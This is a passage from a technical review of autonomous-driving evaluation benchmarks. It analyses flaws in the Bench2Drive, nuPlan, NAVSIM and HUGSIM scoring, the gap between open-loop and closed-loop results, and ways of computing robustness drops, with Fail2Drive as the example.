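| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 56.8 | 37.2 | 153 | 46.2 |
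| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 79.1 | 72.9 | 135 | 37.6 |
| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 36.8 | 25.9 | 226 | 87.7 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 71.8 | 178 | 81.8 |
| Orion | 23.1 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 152 | 75.3 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 251 | 96.6 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 207 | 94.5 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 23.5 | 50.3 | 212 | 87.2 |

VAD drops from first place to fifth and SimLingo from third to last. UniAD stays second, so a car can still drive very poorly while giving a smooth ride for as far as it gets.

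The new sections were designed to produce a low correlation with stationary time, so that result doesn't prove that they measure comfort well. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues looked for outside evidence in the efficiency figures, since driving faster should be less comfortable. The distance-based score falls as efficiency rises (r = −0.69, p = 0.054), while the original score is only weakly related to efficiency (r = −0.41, p = 0.31).

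The correction also removes an apparent conflict between driving well and driving smoothly. The original comfort score fell as the driving score rose (r = −0.73), largely because agents that get stuck score badly on driving and well on comfort. With the distance-based score and an adjustment for speed, no clear relationship remains, though eight agents are too few to rule out a moderate one.

The original comfort score could be misleading in a robustness test, because a sensor fault that makes the car get stuck more often would raise it. Researchers who logged the car's motion at every step can recalculate comfort without rerunning the simulator.

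### Steering by the default controller

Bench2Drive's default controller steers for agents such as UniAD and VAD. It calculates two steering angles, one towards a point about four metres along the agent's path and one towards the route's target point. It uses the second angle whenever it is smaller than the first or the tracking error is large. This rule was meant to reduce jitter on straight roads and help with sudden turn commands, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some scenarios the controller replaced the agent's steering in more than half of all frames.

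This can help or hurt an agent. If the agent mistakenly plans a path three degrees to the left while the target point is straight ahead, the controller drives straight and hides the mistake. But if the agent plans a 12-degree swerve around a parked car and the target point is one degree to the side, the controller steers only one degree and may hit the car.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed this rule and re-ran both agents on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes. They also tested a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point.

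| Agent | Setup | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Default | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD | Default | 53.42 | 30% |
| UniAD | Agent's own steering | 19.76 | 0% |
| UniAD | Own steering, corrected target points | 26.06 | 10% |
| VAD | Default | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD | Agent's own steering | 52.49 | 30% |
| VAD | Own steering, corrected target points | 59.32 | 30% |

UniAD lost almost two thirds of its score and VAD lost nothing, although the two had scored equally well under the default controller. The constant-speed baseline came within five points of both, so an agent can earn nearly half the available points on these routes without perceiving the road.

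The baseline has no camera, so it would also appear perfectly robust to camera noise. The default controller partly protects UniAD in the same way. Whenever the controller steers towards the target point, a corrupted image doesn't affect the steering, so the measured loss in performance will probably be too small.

The problem does not affect every agent on the benchmark. Of the eight that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD pass their planned path to the default controller. The planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* also use it, so the rule may have influenced their scores. In that paper, PLUTO does almost as well with VAD's camera-based perception as with the simulator's true state (61.37 against 64.74). Perception may matter less than people assume, but a controller that often steers by the route would also bring the two scores closer together.

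### Target points unlike those in training

The harness also supplies different target points from those in the training data. During data collection, the target point was a median of 4.94 metres ahead of the car, and between 4.06 and 6.60 metres ahead in 90% of frames. The evaluation code uses a thinned-out version of the route, so the target is much farther away and jumps ahead by tens of metres. In UniAD's runs, the target's median distance from the car was 64.6 metres, and it was behind the car in 13.7% of frames.

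This also affects agents that receive a command such as "turn right" instead of coordinates, because the harness takes the command from the same point on the route. A car can therefore receive "turn right" well before the junction, start to turn, and then receive "straight" when it arrives, which is unlike any sequence in the training data.

The corrected planner follows the full route, with points about a metre apart, and always picks the first point ahead that is more than 4.06 metres away. It can only move forward along the route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues took the 4.06-metre threshold from the training data and did not tune it to improve the driving score. The median distance fell to about six metres for both agents.

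The correction also removed nearly all the frames in which UniAD's target point was behind the car, but for VAD the share of such frames rose from 0.6% to 12.7%. In those frames, VAD had left the intended path and the route ran back behind it, so a better target point couldn't help much.

### How far to trust ten routes

Thinklab-SJTU recommends Dev10 for quick comparisons during development, so that researchers don't tune their agents to all 220 routes. The maintainers chose difficult, representative routes with low-variance results, but each of its ten routes still accounts for ten percentage points of the success rate and up to ten points of the driving score.

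UniAD's average fell by 33.7 points, or about 337 points in total over the ten routes. No route can lose more than 100, so at least four must have got worse, which is hard to explain by one or two unlucky runs. The smaller differences are much weaker evidence. VAD's gain from the corrected target points totals 68 points, which could come from a single route, and the constant-speed baseline trails UniAD by about half the points available on one route. These ten routes don't show whether UniAD and VAD drive better than a car without sensors.

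Larger samples of routes give more accurate success rates. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) reports that its agent succeeded on 72.7% of 44 hand-picked routes, one per scenario type, and on 73.3% of all 220. This close agreement is partly luck, because a random sample of 44 routes would typically be off by about six percentage points at that success rate. For ten routes and a success rate of 30%, the typical error is about 14 points.

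The effect of the two corrections on full-benchmark scores is less clear, because nobody has yet published the default and corrected setups side by side on all 220 routes. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58 on those routes and VAD scored 46.18. The public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard lists UniAD at 45.81 and VAD at 42.35, which would mean a loss of 8 points for UniAD and a gain of 4 for VAD. These changes go in the same directions as in the ten-route results, but UniAD's loss is far smaller. However, *Bench2Drive-Plan* reports only 38.69 for UniAD under the official scoring, and compared with that figure the corrections would lower its score by about one point.

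### Scores near the ceiling

The best systems now match the privileged expert on Bench2Drive. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on AutoMoT, a vision-language driving agent, without changing its weights. It adds programmed skills for situations such as merging and passing obstacles, a small vision-language model that proposes when to use them, and a safety filter. AI coding agents studied the recorded runs and revised the skills.

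| System, version 0.0.3 | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 89.68 | 75.45% |
| AutoMoT with ROSE-Drive | 97.71 | 92.73% |
| PDM-Lite (privileged expert) | 97.02 | 92.27% |

These rates correspond to 204 successful routes for ROSE-Drive and 203 for the expert. The difference in driving score, 0.69 points, is about what an agent would lose if the simulator crashed on two routes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured 96.59 for the expert, PDM-Lite, in their own runs, so its score varies by more than half of that difference. When scores are this close, the ranking depends on a few routes and on chance.

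ROSE-Drive is far below this ceiling on longer routes. On Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that Huang and colleagues kept out of development, the final version of the system scored 52 with AutoMoT, compared with 25 for AutoMoT alone.

ROSE-Drive's gain on version 0.0.3 comes almost entirely from routes that its developers had worked on. AutoMoT's score rose from 76.31 to 97.37 on the 82 development routes, but only from 97.63 to 97.91 on the 138 held-out routes, where the success rate did not change. The developers had deliberately picked routes on which AutoMoT did poorly, so the held-out routes were mostly ones it could already drive. With so little room for improvement, the held-out routes can hardly show whether the added skills work elsewhere.

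Version 0.0.4 provides a better test, with 220 new routes covering the same 44 scenario types. It also has a new training dataset, and Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4* offers versions of the standard agents trained on it. Huang and colleagues built their system on the old routes, then ran it on the new ones before adapting it to them. It raised AutoMoT's score from 84.3 to 95.1 and SimLingo's from 86.6 to 92.7. The skills therefore carry over to new places, at least for familiar types of scenario.

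AutoMoT alone scored 97.63 on the held-out routes of version 0.0.3 and 87.16 on those of version 0.0.4. This gap exaggerates the difference between the versions because the developers set aside different numbers of hard routes, 82 for version 0.0.3 and 60 for version 0.0.4. On all 220 routes, AutoMoT's score fell by about half as much, from 89.68 to 84.32.

| Agent alone, all 220 routes | Version 0.0.3 | Version 0.0.4 |
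|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 89.68 | 84.32 |
| SimLingo | 85.07 | 86.55 |
| TF++ | 84.21 | 86.52 |

SimLingo and TF++ scored slightly higher on the new routes, so those routes are not simply harder, but AutoMoT fell from first to last of the three. AutoMoT may have suited the old routes unusually well, but the scores come from different testers, and chance could explain part of the change. A robustness test that took its baseline from the old routes and its perturbed runs from the new ones would show a 6% loss for AutoMoT and a small gain for SimLingo even if the perturbations had no effect.

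## Scores computed from recorded traffic: nuPlan, NAVSIM and HUGSIM

Tests in nuPlan, NAVSIM and HUGSIM start from recordings of human drivers on real roads, whereas the streets and traffic in CARLA are artificial. A recording shows only what happened around the human driver, so each benchmark must define what an agent sees, and how other road users behave, once the agent drives differently from the human.

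| Benchmark | Agent's input | Other road users | Length of drive | Path scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | True object list and map | Replayed, or vehicles that react by rule | Usually 15 s, with ten plans per second | The path driven |
| NAVSIM v1 | Recorded sensor data | Replayed | 4 s from a single plan | The plan, as a simulated car follows it |
| NAVSIM v2 | Recorded images, then rendered ones | Vehicles react by rule, the rest replayed | 4 s, then 4 s from a new starting point | As in v1 |
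| HUGSIM | Rendered images | Replayed, rule-following or aggressive | Up to 50 s on some scenes | Mostly the plan at each step, plus the distance driven |

### Why open-loop error misled researchers

AD-MLP, a small neural network from 2023, exposed the weakness of displacement error, the usual open-loop measure of the distance between a planned path and the human driver's. The network receives the car's velocity, acceleration, past path and a command such as "turn left", but no information about the road or the traffic. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that the network's displacement errors still matched those of the best agents on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. About 75% of the scenes there are simple straight driving, where a car that continues its current motion stays close to the human's path. Agents also received a command derived from the end point of the human's path, which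 gave them information about the path they were scored against.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* includes a closed-loop test of AD-MLP on 70 nuScenes scenes in HUGSIM. The agent covered 13.4% of the route on average and scored 6.5 out of 100. UniAD scored 19.4, VAD scored 31.9, and LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser, scored 46.7. Unlike the other three, AD-MLP had trained on additional simulated drives, so a lack of suitable training data is unlikely to explain its low score.

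### nuPlan

*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan et al., 2021) announced a closed-loop benchmark for learned planners that starts from recorded drives. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes the finished version, which contains 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Agents in its closed-loop tests receive a list of other road users' positions, so the tests do not measure perception.

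The benchmark has two kinds of traffic. In the non-reactive version, all other road users follow the recording. In the reactive version, pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording, but vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance to the vehicle ahead.

The score for a scenario is a product of multipliers *m* and a weighted average of sub-scores *s*:

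$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \cdot \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers check for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. Any one of them can set the whole score to zero, as happens when a car never moves. The weighted average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). Bench2Drive's faulty comfort score began as a copy of this comfort check.

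Karnchanachari and colleagues tested four simple agents in open and closed loop:

| Agent | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM agent (rules) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster agent (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver was three times as good as the IDM agent at predicting what the human would do, but it drove worse. The IDM agent may have had an advantage in reactive traffic because the other vehicles used nearly the same rules. That similarity can explain only part of the result, since the IDM agent also led in replayed traffic, but it may matter more for stronger agents. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based traffic with learned traffic and found that rule-based agents lost their advantage, while learned agents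 improved.

Open-loop scores can also misstate the size of a performance loss. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities. Its open-loop score was 37% lower in Boston than in Las Vegas, but its score in reactive traffic was only 12% lower. In Singapore, where people drive on the left, the two losses were almost the same, at 69% and 68%, so no fixed factor converts one kind of loss into the other.

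The winner of the first public nuPlan challenge was a mostly rule-based planner that scored 0.895, averaged over the open-loop test and both closed-loop tests. The planner generated a few paths around the lane centre at different speeds, picked the best by a set of criteria, and used a learned model only to correct the later part of the plan.

### NAVSIM and the PDM score

NAVSIM was designed for agents that use cameras and LiDAR. It gives the agent the sensor data from one moment in a recording, along with the car's speed, acceleration and a command. The agent plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of a car along this plan at ten steps per second, while the other road users follow the recording. The resulting path receives a PDM score, named after the rule-based planner from which NAVSIM's developers took the scoring function:

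$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no collisions) is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the car's progress as a fraction of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely achieve.
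- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit someone by continuing at its current speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is based on limits for acceleration and jerk.

If an agent's plan takes the car 24 metres along the route and PDM-Closed could have safely covered 30 metres, ego progress is 0.8. The table shows the score if no other term fails and if one does.

| What happens | Calculation | PDM score |
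|---|---|---|
| Nothing else goes wrong | 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.92 |
| The car brakes too hard | 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 0)/12 | 0.75 |
| The car gets too close to another vehicle | 1 × 1 × (4 + 0 + 2)/12 | 0.50 |
| The car hits a barrier | 0.5 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.46 |
| The car leaves the drivable area | 1 × 0 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0 |

A brief departure from the road at the end of the plan therefore lowers the score as much as driving straight off it. The benchmark score is the mean over all scenes, about 12,000 in the standard test set. TransFuser left the drivable area in 7.2% of the scenes, so it could not have scored more than 92.8. It scored 84.0, and the human drivers scored 94.8. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 challenge, scored 91.3.

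NAVSIM also removes the easy scenes that had helped AD-MLP. In the unfiltered data, a car that holds its speed and heading scores 79. NAVSIM drops every scene in which this car scores above 80 and, to exclude labelling errors, every scene in which the human scores below 80. On the resulting test set, the same car scores 20.6. A network that receives only the car's own motion and the command still scores 65.6, far below the agents with sensors but more than three quarters of TransFuser's score.

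### Why NAVSIM is only partly closed-loop

In NAVSIM, a simulated car follows the agent's plan and can hit something or leave the road. The agent gets no new images while the car follows the plan, so it does not see the results. Other road users do not respond to the car.

The agent in the earlier example steers one degree too far left at 10 m/s, so a single four-second plan ends 0.70 metres to the side. The car has 0.85 metres of room, so it stays in its lane and passes the test. In a closed-loop test, the agent repeats the error every second, and the car is 1.75 metres off after four seconds. NAVSIM can't distinguish this agent from one that would have noticed the drift and steered back.

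NAVSIM's developers checked how much this matters with 151 agents in the nuPlan simulator. For all five types of agent, the PDM score agreed more closely with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The agreement improved when they shortened the closed-loop drives from 15 seconds to four. Making the traffic reactive had little effect, so the missing feedback to the agent probably matters more than the missing reactions of other drivers.

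### The restarts in NAVSIM v2

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a test of recovery in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. After its first plan, the agent has to plan again from several positions near where the human driver was four seconds later. These positions are five metres apart along the road and up to two metres to either side, in steps of half a metre. Cao and colleagues rendered the camera images in advance with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to recorded images.

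The restarts near the end of the agent's first plan count most. If *d* is the distance in metres between that end point and a restart position, the restart has the weight

$$w = e^{-d^2/0.2}$$

before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A restart half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at the exact spot, and a restart one metre away counts less than 1% as much. The final score is the first plan's score multiplied by the weighted average for the restarts, so an agent with 0.9 and 0.7 ends up with 0.63.

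Each plan receives an extended PDM score:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \text{DDC} \cdot \text{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new multipliers cover driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) joins the average, and two comfort terms (HC and EC) replace the old one. The score ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, such as crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. This avoids some unfair penalties but can excuse bad driving. Other vehicles now react to the car being scored, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

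Cao and colleagues compared the new method's scores with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives by 83 agents in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89 (R² of about 0.8), against 0.83 (about 0.7) for a single plan without restarts. The method needs 13 plans per scene, while a closed-loop drive needs 80. The agents ranged from cars at constant speed to strong planners, and a high correlation over such a wide range does not show that the score can rank two good agents correctly. The agents also read true object lists because nuPlan can't supply camera images, so the correlation may be lower for the camera-based agents that use the benchmark. Cao and colleagues had to leave traffic lights, lane keeping and one comfort term out of the comparison.

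Comparing LTF's scores separates the effect of the rendered images from that of the new positions. LTF scored 62.3 on the first plan with real images, 61.0 with rendered images of the same scenes, and 44.2 on the restarts. Rendering therefore lowered its score by 1.3 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 16.8, or 28%. Some of that second drop may come from the traffic situation rather than the unfamiliar position, since the restarts take place four seconds later, when the traffic is different.

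Scores on version 2 are much lower than on version 1, partly because the scenes are harder. In March 2026, the camera-based agent DrivoR had the highest score of any learned agent on the public leaderboard, at 54.5. PDM-Closed, which reads the true state, scored 56.6. Some papers report the extended score on version 1's scenes without restarts and call the result "NAVSIM v2". Cao and colleagues advise against this, and the resulting scores are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

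### HUGSIM and the path it scores

HUGSIM (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) closes the loop for camera-based agents. It also uses Gaussian splatting, but it renders new images during the drive from the car's current position. The scenes come from four collections of recorded drives. Some vehicles replay the recording, while others follow the IDM or, where no detailed map is available, drive at constant speed. Aggressive vehicles predict the ego vehicle's path and choose the feasible path that brings them closest to it.

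*PlanWAM* (2026) describes the four difficulty levels. The 80 easy scenarios have no added vehicles, and the 157 medium ones typically have one vehicle at constant speed. The 96 hard scenarios include some attackers, and the 103 extreme ones have attackers that try to intercept the car.

The HD-Score multiplies route completion *R* by the average quality over all *T* time steps:

$$\text{HD-Score} = R \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{NC}_t \cdot \text{DAC}_t \cdot \frac{5\,\text{TTC}_t + 2\,\text{COM}_t}{7}$$

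Zhou and colleagues do not specify the weights in their formula. Later papers such as *Latent-WAM++* (2026) give the values 5 and 2. COM stands for comfort. The formula has no term for progress at each step because Zhou and colleagues did not want to treat PDM-Closed's driving as the standard when several driving styles may be acceptable.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues object that this score still judges the path the agent predicts instead of the one the car drives. The definitions support their objection, because Zhou and colleagues refer readers to NAVSIM for the sub-scores, and NAVSIM applies those sub-scores to a four-second plan.

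The published results also fit this reading. In the tests in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation*, a collision ends the run, so if NC counted only real collisions, it could fail only at the last time step. UniAD covered 39% of the route length on routes that took the human driver 20 seconds. At four steps per second, a typical run probably had about 30 steps, so with at most one failure per run, NC should have averaged well above 90%. The reported figure is 56.9%. If this is an average over time steps, most of the failures must have been collisions in plans that the car did not carry out.

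The criticism applies to only part of the score, however. The agent makes each plan from the position its earlier driving led to. Route completion also depends on the distance actually driven, and a collision limits it by ending the run. AD-MLP, for example, passed the collision check in 80.2% of cases, more than UniAD, VAD or LTF, but its low route completion kept its score at 6.5.

In a robustness test, scoring the agent's plans rather than its actual driving could overstate or understate the loss in performance. A perturbation that makes the far end of each plan unsafe lowers the score even if the agent always corrects the plan in time. Camera noise that makes the plan jump from side to side at every step makes the ride jerky, but the comfort term can miss this because each plan may be smooth on its own.

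*Latent-WAM++* (November 2026) reports an HD-Score of 30.1 over all 436 scenarios for an agent trained only on NAVSIM data. Scores on other selections of scenes can be far higher. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation*, a version of VAD trained further in the simulator reached 67.0 on the 70 familiar nuScenes scenes. Methods also differ among papers that start from the full set. *VLG-Drive* (2026) leaves out 16 scenarios that the released code cannot run. Within each difficulty level, *DriveWLA* (2026) gives equal weight to the four source collections, while *PlanWAM* gives equal weight to every scenario.

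### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones

Some agents now have reported scores at or near human level on open-loop benchmarks such as NAVSIM. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents can also drive in a closed loop. They converted 421 scenes from NAVSIM v2's test set, and scenes from two other collections, into a simulator with a conventional game engine. They preferred this to HUGSIM's rendering because agents can mistake HUGSIM's blurring around moving vehicles for obstacles. All agents use the same controllers, and the traffic can be replayed, rule-based or adversarial. The driving score is route completion multiplied by the average extended PDM score, which is computed without its progress term.

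In eight-second drives with replayed traffic, the recorded human driver scored 91.1. The best unmodified agent was openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, with 64.8. UniAD and VAD, both trained on Bench2Drive, scored 31.0 and 26.3.

Zhao and colleagues then compared five agents' open-loop scores over four seconds with their closed-loop scores over 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores predicted the four-second closed-loop scores well, but the correlation fell rapidly for drives longer than the agents' four-second plans. With only five agents, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But NAVSIM's developers found the same trend with 151 agents and a different simulator, so the decline is probably real.

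The restarts in NAVSIM v2 do not seem to solve the problem. Four camera-based agents have results on both the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard and BridgeSim's version of the same scenes. RAP trains on additional simplified renderings of each scene, and LTFv6 is related to TFv6 but uses only cameras.

| Agent | NAVSIM v2 | BridgeSim, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
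| LTF | 25.1 | 50.1 |

The two rankings are unrelated, and LTF goes from last place to second. The game engine's images may explain some of this, since they look unlike the real ones in the training data and may impair some agents more than others. Zhao and colleagues found that such images greatly increased prediction errors, but that adjusting the agents' internal image features reversed much of the increase.

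Training on open-loop scores can make closed-loop driving worse. DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, rewarding plans that score well in open-loop tests. Zhao and colleagues report that it beats DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM but scores lower in BridgeSim, with 29.8 against 43.3.

Zhao and colleagues improved three agents without retraining their planners. Their method adjusts the image features, chooses among an agent's candidate plans by estimated closed-loop value, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. The score of one agent, RAP, rose from 52.1 to 80.9. But the method estimates value with the same extended PDM score that the benchmark uses, and it also uses an accurate map and the speeds of other road users. Part of the gain therefore comes from optimising the benchmark's own score with information that RAP did not have before.

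## Computing the drop from a baseline

There are several ways to express the difference between an agent's baseline score and its score under a perturbation, and the choice can affect which agent looks more robust.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and retained share

With *B* for the baseline score and *P* for the perturbed score, the three common measures are

$$\text{absolute drop} = B - P, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{B-P}{B}, \qquad \text{retained share} = \frac{P}{B}$$

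On the benchmark Fail2Drive, SimLingo has a driving score of 82.6 on familiar routes and 71.7 on altered ones. The absolute drop is 10.9 points, the relative drop is 13.2% and the retained share is 86.8%. Papers often print the relative drop in brackets after the perturbed score. When the score is a percentage, as success rate is, readers can easily mistake the relative drop for percentage points.

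Many perturbations come in several severities, such as weak, medium and strong camera noise. Testers can then average the retained share over all *L* severities:

$$\text{mean retained share} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{P_l}{B}$$

Some perception benchmarks, which score object detection instead of driving, call this average the resilience rate. Agents with the same average can respond to noise very differently. Suppose one agent scores 80 without noise and 76, 60 and 20 at the three noise levels. It retains 95%, 75% and 25% of its score, or 65% on average. A second agent also scores 80 without noise but drops to 52 at every level, so its average is also 65%. The first agent does well under weak noise and fails under strong noise, while the second loses about a third of its score even at the weakest level. The average also depends on which levels the tester picks. Without the strongest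 level, the first agent's average rises to 85% and the second's stays at 65%.

### Averaging over routes

The mean absolute drop is the same whether the tester averages the per-route differences or subtracts one mean score from the other. *ICR-Drive* averages the differences. It runs each route with the original instruction and with a reworded one, using the same simulator settings and seed, then takes the difference in score for that route and averages over routes.

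For relative drops, the order matters. Suppose an agent has baselines of 100 and 20 on two routes and scores 50 and 20 under a perturbation. Its mean score falls from 60 to 35, a relative drop of 41.7%. But the drops on the individual routes are 50% and 0%, which average 25%. If *d* is the relative drop on a route, the two results are related by

$$\frac{\sum_i (B_i - P_i)}{\sum_i B_i} = \sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{B_i}{\sum_j B_j}$$

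The drop in the mean score is therefore a weighted average of the drops on the individual routes, with the most weight on routes that the agent normally drives well. In the example, the 50% drop has a weight of 100/120. If the perturbation had halved the score on the weaker route instead, the mean score would have fallen by only 8.3%, while the average of the two drops would still be 25%.

The ratio of mean scores gives the share of its total points that the agent loses. The mean of the ratios gives the average percentage loss per route, but it becomes unreliable when some baselines are very low. If the score on one route rises from 2 to 6, that 200% gain cancels 50% losses on four other routes.

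A route's relative drop is undefined if its baseline score is zero, because the formula divides by the baseline. In CARLA, the penalty factor never reaches zero, but a car that never moves has a driving score of zero. In NAVSIM, leaving the drivable area once reduces the score to zero.

Leaving such routes out biases the result. In a single run, each route is either a success or a failure, so leaving out the failures keeps only routes on which the agent cannot improve. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 routes in the baseline run. Under the perturbation, it fails 15 of those 40 but succeeds on 7 others. Its success rate falls from 40% to 32%, a relative drop of 20%, but on the routes with a non-zero baseline the drop is 37.5%. Some of those 15 routes would probably have failed in a second unperturbed run as well, because results vary by chance.

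The ratio of mean scores avoids these problems as long as the agent scores above zero on at least one route. Gerstenecker and colleagues say they compute the relative difference for each pair of routes in Fail2Drive, but the drops they report equal those computed from the ratio of mean scores.

### How Fail2Drive pairs its routes

Fail2Drive has 200 routes in CARLA's Town13, with an average length of 219 metres. They form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic. The familiar route contains a standard CARLA scenario or no scenario at all, and the altered route contains one deliberate change. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes in four categories:

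| Category | What the altered route does | Mean relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adds something irrelevant, such as a construction site in the opposite lane | 4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | Changes something the car must brake for, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Visual, lateral | Changes an obstacle the car must steer around | 33.6% |
| Behaviour | Requires an action that is rare in training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

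The last column averages over HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0, the four agents that score above 70 on the familiar routes. It uses the benchmark's combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR):

$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers. A driving score of 90 and a success rate of 30% have a harmonic mean of 45, while their ordinary average is 60.

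Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned agents with three evaluation seeds each and averaged the results. They also ran an extended version of the privileged expert PDM-Lite. The benchmark's rules allow developers to pretrain on outside data but not to train on its routes, scenario definitions or new objects.

| Agent | Driving score, familiar | Driving score, altered | Relative drop | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, altered | Relative drop |
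|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 | 24.5 | 0.8% | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| Orion | 53.0 | 51.2 | 3.4% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| UniAD | 47.5 | 44.0 | 7.4% | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| HiP-AD | 74.1 | 67.1 | 9.4% | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| TF++ | 83.3 | 75.4 | 9.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| SimLingo | 82.6 | 71.7 | 13.2% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 16.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
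| Expert | 95.6 | 94.0 | 1.7% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The headline result is an average relative drop of 22.8% in success rate for the seven learned agents. In absolute terms, the success rate fell by 15 percentage points on average, from 63% to 48%. The driving score fell by only 8.6% on average, because an agent that fails a route usually still gets partial credit.

### Small drops and low scores

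The table lists the learned agents by their relative drop in driving score, which almost reverses their order by score on the altered routes. TCP has the smallest drop, 0.8%, but the lowest score on those routes, while PlanT 2.0 has the largest drop, 16.5%, and the second-highest score. The rank correlation between a small drop and a high score on the altered routes is −0.86, where −1 would be a complete reversal.

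The remaining score is more useful for choosing an agent to drive on the altered routes, while the drop helps a developer judge how far a good result on familiar routes can be trusted elsewhere. PlanT 2.0's baseline overstates its performance on the altered routes by more than 14 points, and TCP's by almost nothing.

TCP's driving score hardly moves, but its success rate falls by 19.7%, about as much as HiP-AD's. With success rates, Orion rather than TCP has the smallest drop, and the reversal is much weaker, at −0.32.

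TCP's mean driving score on the familiar routes (24.7) is also lower than its success rate (39.1%), which would be impossible if every successful route scored 100. The successful routes can have averaged at most 63 points. Slow driving may explain this. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026), which tests a supervisory system for driving agents on the same benchmark, counts a route as successful even if the agent drove too slowly or left its lane, although both lower the driving score. If TCP lost fewer points to these penalties on the altered routes, that could have offset its additional failures.

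### When the baseline is very low

Relative changes can be misleading when the baseline is near zero, as the results for the visual, lateral category show. UniAD's harmonic mean in this category rises from about 7 on the familiar routes to 13 on the altered ones, an improvement of 84%. Orion's rises from about 23 to 34, an improvement of 48%. Both agents' scores on such routes probably depend mostly on chance, since unfamiliar obstacles are unlikely to improve their driving.

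These two gains almost cancel the other agents' losses, so the relative drop in this category averages just 0.5% over all seven agents. Averaging the agents' scores before calculating the drop gives 24%. The four stronger agents alone lose 33.6%. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided most of this problem by limiting their detailed analysis to agents with a reasonable baseline.

The same thing happens with perturbed instructions. *ICR-Drive* tested LMDrive, an agent that follows verbal directions, on a set of short routes and on the full set, which includes longer ones.

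| Instruction | Short routes | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 35.63 |
| With typing errors and odd capitals or punctuation | 56.03 | 45.07 |
| Misleading, such as "turn right" for "turn left" | 36.76 | 31.24 |

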